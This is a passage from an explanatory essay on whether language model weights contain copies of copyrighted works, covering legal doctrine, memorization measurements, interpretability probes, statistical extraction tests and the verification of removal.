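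The capacity estimate of 3.6 bits per parameter supports him, at least for the average text. At that rate, a model with 70 billion parameters could hold about 250 billion bits. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens, which leaves one bit for every 60 tokens, too little for any compression method to store the whole collection.

An average doesn't show whether a model has memorized a particular book, though. Even at a generous ten bits per token, a novel of 100,000 tokens would take up a million bits, or 0.0004 percent of that capacity. Sag accepts that models memorize some works, particularly those that appear many times in the training data. He also describes the "Snoopy problem", in which a model that has seen many pictures of Snoopy can learn to draw him without memorizing any one picture. Copyright protects the character as well as the pictures, so the model can infringe by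 learning what the pictures have in common.

Lemley and Cooper predict a narrower rule than Cooper and Grimmelmann's argument implies. They accept that weights can encode a work in some form, but expect courts to find a copy only where the work is straightforward to extract. They present this rule as the most likely outcome under current law, but call it unsatisfying as policy and suggest changing the law. The article discloses that Lemley has represented defendants in *Andersen*, *Kadrey* and *Bartz*.

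The rule fits the US definition well, because that definition depends on whether people can reproduce the work from the object. Under the rule, a model also would not count as an infringing copy of a book merely because someone could get a page of the book from it after thousands of attempts.

It is hard to decide what counts as straightforward. Llama 3.1 70B and *Harry Potter* are an easy case, since the model produced nearly the whole book from its first few words. Toni Morrison's *Beloved* is harder, because the same model needed prompts of 800 tokens to recite most of it, and someone who can supply that much text from every part of a novel already has the novel.

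A court would also have to decide whether to consider the weights alone or the product built around them. A filter can stop a chatbot from showing lyrics to users, but engineers with access to the weights can still extract the lyrics. Cooper and Grimmelmann hold that the copy exists with or without the filter. Under a functional test, the same weights might count as a copy if a company publishes them for download, but not if it keeps them on its own servers behind a working filter.

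## Does the legal distinction correspond to a difference in mechanism?

Copyright law separates expression from ideas and facts, while interpretability researchers try to separate stored wording from more abstract content. The two distinctions look similar but don't coincide, since there are examples of all four combinations.

| | Stored as wording | Stored as something more abstract |
|---|---|---|
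| Protected by copyright | The lyrics of "Atemlos" | The detailed plot of a novel, or a well-developed character |
| Free for anyone to use | The Gettysburg Address | The fact that Dublin is the capital of Ireland, or a rule for addition |

If the legal and mechanistic distinctions matched, the table would contain only the lyrics and the facts and rules. The Gettysburg Address is a counterexample, because a model can recite text that is free of copyright just as it recites protected text. A novel's legal status also changes when its copyright expires, without any change to a model's weights.

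The best-developed attempt to divide a language model's weights doesn't separate wording from meaning either. It edited the model by loss curvature, which removed rare facts along with rare sentences.

### Protection beyond exact wording

Plots and characters are a mismatch in the other direction, because copyright can protect them even when someone retells them in new words. In *Nichols v. Universal*, Anne Nichols claimed that the film *The Cohens and Kellys* copied her play *Abie's Irish Rose*. Judge Learned Hand wrote that protection can't stop at the literal text, "else a plagiarist would escape by immaterial variations". The two works shared a quarrel between a Jewish and an Irish father, the marriage of their children, a grandchild and a reconciliation. Hand found this too general to protect. Lawyers call his method, which describes a work in increasingly general terms, the abstractions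 test.

For the first *Harry Potter* book, the descriptions might run like this:

1. The exact sentence in which the Dursleys are "perfectly normal, thank you very much".
2. A baby survives an attack by a dark wizard and grows up with an aunt and uncle who hide his past, until a giant tells him that he is a wizard.
3. An orphan discovers that he has magical powers and goes away to school.
4. A child turns out to be special.

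Copyright covers the first description but not the fourth. The second may well be protected if the names and the order of events are filled in, while the third probably isn't. Only the first concerns surface form, but copyright extends further, so even a perfect detector of stored wording would miss some protected content.

Language models reproduce content of this kind. *CopyBench* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2024) measured literal copying by giving models 200 words from a copyrighted novel and comparing the output with the next 50. For non-literal copying, it gave models the beginning of a story based on an event in one of 118 novels and asked for an original story. GPT-4 listed each novel's main events from a study guide, and a smaller model checked which of them appeared in the output. A story counted as copying if it contained more than five of these events or named more than three of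 the novel's characters who weren't in the prompt.

| Model | Literal copying | Events | Characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.2% | 2.3% | 4.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 10.5% | 6.9% | 15.6% |
| Llama 3 70B with a filter against exact copying | 0.6% | 7.2% | 15.5% |
| Llama 3 70B trained to follow instructions | 0.2% | 1.2% | 4.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.0% | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.4% | 3.4% | 4.5% |

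The filter rejects any token that would complete a copied run of words. It nearly eliminated literal copying but had almost no effect on the copying of events and characters, so the model can reproduce those without repeating the novel's word sequences. Instruction training reduced all three kinds of copying in Llama 3 70B. In Mixtral 8x7B, it reduced literal copying but raised the rate of event copying from 1.3 to 2.0 percent.

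The rates are rough because human annotators agreed with only 68 percent of the events that the checker flagged, and because a character's name is a weak stand-in for the character. The models may also have learned these plots from study guides, reviews and film summaries, not only from the novels. Such retellings resemble the varied biographies that helped small models turn recited text into usable facts, so a famous plot is a good candidate for abstract storage.

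Even if a model learned a novel's plot second-hand, that might not help its developer in court. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) explains that to prove copying, a plaintiff must show substantial similarity and access. Access means only a reasonable opportunity to see the original, which a developer who trained on the novel had.

*Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a framework that follows the law more closely, drawing on EU copyright doctrine to compare plot structure, character development, narrative voice and the arrangement of incidents. Plot and character scores from the closest earlier tool correlated with human ratings at 0.72 to 0.85. Both methods compare finished texts, so they can't show how a model stores a plot.

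### Looking for plots inside a model

Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *ISACL*, tried to predict copying from a model's activations before the model had written anything. They averaged the final layer's activations over the prompt and trained a classifier to predict whether the continuation would closely resemble the original. For literal copying by Llama 3.1 70B, the classifier was right about 92 percent of the time. For copying of events and characters, its accuracy was 47 to 63 percent, compared with about 50 percent for guessing.

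The non-literal data set was smaller, which may explain part of the gap. The 92 percent is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers kept only the most and least similar 30 percent of cases and divided passages from about 20 well-known books at random between training and testing. The classifier could therefore be recognizing books that the model had learned well. In any case, it predicts what the output will resemble and doesn't locate stored content.

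In *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms*, Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) looked for features that respond to storytelling in general. They scored texts from 1 to 5 on the extent to which the texts had characters who act and feel, a clear sequence of events, and a vivid world. In Llama 3.1 8B, 1,211 autoencoder features, about 0.1 percent of the total, were more active on texts with higher scores. Switching them off lowered the scores of the model's own stories by 1.0 to 1.5 points, while switching off the same number of random features lowered them by about 0.1. With only the features for characters switched off, the model gave repair advice when asked for a story about repairing a bicycle.

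Some of the features had labels such as "punctuation and sentence endings", so the set mixes narrative with surface cues. The set also represents something more general than even the fourth description of *Harry Potter*, and nobody can own what it represents.

It isn't clear whether anyone has searched a model for the plot of a particular novel, which is what a copyright claim would concern. Researchers could invent a plot, train a model on many retellings that share no wording, and look for the weights it needs to retell the story. Comparing those weights with the ones it needs to recite a single version would test the top row of the table directly.

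### Memorization without infringement, and the reverse

*We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues, 2026) argues that memorization is neither sufficient nor necessary for infringement. Courts first set aside the unprotected elements of a work, and the amount of original expression left determines how far protection extends. A news report that mainly conveys facts gets "thin" protection, which covers only verbatim or nearly verbatim copying. A novel with developed characters gets "thick" protection, which also covers some retellings.

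A model that memorizes a phone number therefore doesn't infringe anything. Conversely, Super Mario poses the same problem as Snoopy. Haviv and colleagues include several recognizable pictures of Mario that, to their knowledge, weren't in the training data.

Both points are right, and the distinction shows where interpretability would be most useful to a court. A reliable detector of memorized wording would detect nearly all the legally relevant copying from a news report, but only part of it from a novel. How often something appears is also not a reliable sign of whether it is protected. A mannequin that appears in thousands of product photographs may become too generic to protect, while Mario stays protected however often he appears.

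Their claim that extracting a work doesn't show that the model contains a copy is more doubtful. They point out that people who extract text usually already know some of it, for example when they prompt with passages from *The Great Gatsby* to obtain more of the book. They compare this to studies that reconstruct a picture from someone's brain activity, which don't show that the brain holds a copy. They add that an encrypted PDF is arguably not a copy if nobody has the key, although it contains the same information as the readable file.

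Lemley and Cooper reply that the brain-scan comparison is misleading. A scanner records only indirect traces, and a separate system trained on images turns them into a picture. In extraction, the model under study produces the text itself. Control tests can also show whether the text comes from the prompt. Cooper and colleagues found that longer prompts didn't help Llama reproduce a novel that wasn't in its training data.

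The encrypted file is a better argument, but it is about access to the information rather than its presence. The two sides disagree less about access than they seem to, since Lemley and Cooper expect courts to find a copy only where extraction is straightforward. They contrast a model with Microsoft Word, which has every letter needed for *Hamlet* but still requires the user to type the play. The useful comparison is between the amount of text the user enters and the amount that comes out. Llama 3.1 70B needed only the first few words of *Harry Potter*, so the model contained the book in a way that Word doesn't contain *Hamlet*.

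Haviv and colleagues also stress the user's role, citing American cases in which the person who pressed the button, not the machine's owner, made the copy. The user's role may affect who is liable for an output, but not what the weights already contained.

### Do weights belong with ideas?

Some critics of the Munich ruling against OpenAI think the court blurred copyright's distinction between ideas and expression. *Copyright in Formaldehyde*, a post on Wolters Kluwer's legal blog, describes a model's parameters as "closer to facts, statistics and functional logic than to expressive form". It places them on the idea side and treats memorization as a defect affecting a small part of the training data.

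According to the post, GEMA sometimes obtained lyrics from GPT-4 by asking simple questions. For the newer GPT-4o, GEMA's lawyers set up custom versions, told them they knew all song lyrics, switched off web search and asked repeatedly. Some answers mixed correct lines with invented ones. OpenAI objected that the lawyers had provoked these results.

The unusual setup matters for estimating how often an ordinary user would see the lyrics, but it does little to weaken the inference that the words came from the weights. Telling a model that it knows all lyrics doesn't supply any, and switching off web search removes the most obvious outside source.

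Classifying all weights as ideas also confuses content with format. A rule for addition and a song can both be stored as weights, just as a textbook and a novel can both be printed in ink. The post makes an exception for "pathological pockets of memorisation". Outside these pockets, according to the post, nobody can recover the lyrics of "Atemlos" from the parameters, yet "Atemlos" is one of the nine songs in the case. The critics have a stronger argument when they warn against generalizing, because evidence about nine songs doesn't show that a model contains everything it trained on.

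Lemley and Cooper take the opposing view, that distributed storage is still storage. They accept that nobody, including developers, can point to the weights that hold a particular book the way one could point to the bits of a text file, but they maintain that the information is there. This is the stronger position. GPT-Neo output a 64-digit code that no general knowledge of language could supply, although nobody had identified every weight involved. Because the tools for locating passages are limited, failing to find one does not show that it is absent.

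### Did the words come from training?

A plaintiff who has a suspicious output must rule out chance and general skill. The best current evidence comes from a model's token probabilities rather than from its neurons or features. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, compare the probability of a suspected training passage with those of N similar passages that the model can't have seen. From this they calculate

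p = (1 + number of unseen passages that score at least as high) ÷ (N + 1)

If 49 of 4,999 unseen passages score at least as high as the suspect one, p is 50 ÷ 5,000, or 1 percent. A researcher who counts a passage as memorized only when p is at most 1 percent will wrongly flag at most 1 percent of unseen passages on average, provided the suspect passage and the unseen passages are comparable.

They tested this on Wikipedia text with OLMo 2 32B. When the missing part was 10 tokens long, the model completed 7.54 percent of training passages exactly, but the false-positive rate was 1.84 percent, about a quarter as high. At 50 tokens the figures were 0.74 and 0.04 percent, and the one apparent false positive was text that the model had probably seen. Short quotations are therefore poor evidence of memorization. An existing method that searches for a brief prompt to elicit a quotation worked on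 a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, but it also worked on a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made long after the model was trained.

For whole books, the researchers compared each book with a later one by the same author. They removed old quotations from the newer book, then counted a 50-token passage from the older book as memorized if Llama 3.1 70B gave it a higher probability than any passage in the newer one. By this standard, the model had memorized 68.5 percent of *The Da Vinci Code*, 53.3 percent of *The Hunger Games* and almost none of *Killer Instinct*. This version of the test has no false-positive rate because it compares only two documents.

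The highest threshold was only 10⁻²¹, which a 50-token passage reaches if each token has a probability of about 38 percent. It would take about 3 × 10²¹ attempts to have a 95 percent chance of generating such a passage. Within 100,000 attempts, only 12.3 percent of *The Da Vinci Code* could be extracted word for word. Much of what counts as memorized at these thresholds would therefore not be a copy under the test that Lemley and Cooper expect courts to adopt.

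Passages just above the threshold could also have another explanation. If a model has learned the plot and characters of *The Da Vinci Code* from reviews, it should predict the novel's sentences better than those of an unfamiliar book, even if it hasn't stored their wording. This probably doesn't explain most of the result, since 55.6 percent of the novel still qualifies when the threshold is 100,000 times higher.

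To rely on such evidence, a court would need long passages, access to the model's probabilities and a comparison text that both sides accept. Good comparisons don't always exist. For the Sherlock Holmes stories, for example, there can be no new text by Arthur Conan Doyle to compare against. The expert would also have to report how many passages the plaintiff tested, because at a 1 percent false-positive rate, testing 1,000 unseen passages would produce about ten false matches. The test can support a claim of memorization but can't clear a defendant, because a passage that fails it may still be in the weights.

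### Is a removed passage gone?

Plaintiffs in several American cases have asked for models to be destroyed. Removing their works from the models would be less drastic, but Lemley and Cooper call complete removal very difficult and perhaps impossible, and warn that it can harm a model in unexpected ways. They also cite research in which further training on some books enabled models to recite other books from their original training. A model that seems unable to recite a text can therefore become able to do so without being trained on that text again.

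A single successful extraction proves that removal failed, but proving that removal worked is much harder. In Huang's tests, GPT-Neo produced many supposedly removed passages when the researchers altered the prompts. There is no general error rate for concluding that a passage has been removed.

A court could at least ask for an upper limit on the success rate of an agreed set of prompts. If n prompts drawn at random from the set all fail, the set's success rate is below about 3 ÷ n with 95 percent confidence, or 0.3 percent for 1,000 prompts. The limit doesn't apply to prompts outside the set or to the model after further training.

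Inspecting the weights doesn't avoid this problem, because current methods can't certify that a passage is absent. When researchers planted personal details in known weights, the best existing forgetting method suppressed the details but mostly changed other weights. An independent examiner could use the same design to help measure inspection errors by planting artificial passages in a copy of the model, having the developer remove them by its usual method, and recording how often inspectors miss what remains. Retraining the model without the work and its near-copies would give stronger assurance but cost much more.

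The law may not require perfect removal. Lemley and Cooper suggest that a court might treat a copy as too trivial to infringe if it is very hard to extract from the model, though they acknowledge that this would extend existing doctrine.

### How much is general language ability?

A developer might argue that its model generated a passage mostly from its knowledge of English. Huang's paired models offer some support, since the model trained without the inserted passages could still predict about a quarter of their tokens. But the proportion depends heavily on the unit of measurement.

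In the earlier example, a 50-token passage needs 150 bits with a reference model and 10 with the trained one. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, random guessing would need about 780 bits. The reference model saves 630 of these and the trained model saves 770, so general ability seems to account for 82 percent of the trained model's success. An expert could report that figure truthfully and still badly mislead a court, because the reference model's chance of writing the passage is only 1 in 2¹⁵⁰, or about 1 in 10⁴⁵.

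No error rate is available for such estimates, partly because researchers haven't agreed on what the correct answer would be. A credible estimate would need a reference model trained on the same data, but with the work, its near-copies and quotations from it removed. For a commercial model, usually only the developer could build one. The expert should also give the probability of the whole passage alongside any percentage.

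Even a good estimate might have little legal weight. Copying a small part of a work can infringe if that part is protected, and an author's sentence doesn't lose protection because a model could have guessed some of its words. Predictability could matter more when a court decides which phrases are too generic to protect. Haviv and colleagues favour using generative models to help judge this, assuming that the models' training data reflect how common an expression is. But a model that has memorized *Harry Potter* would be a poor tool for judging the book's originality, because it would easily predict even the most distinctive sentences.
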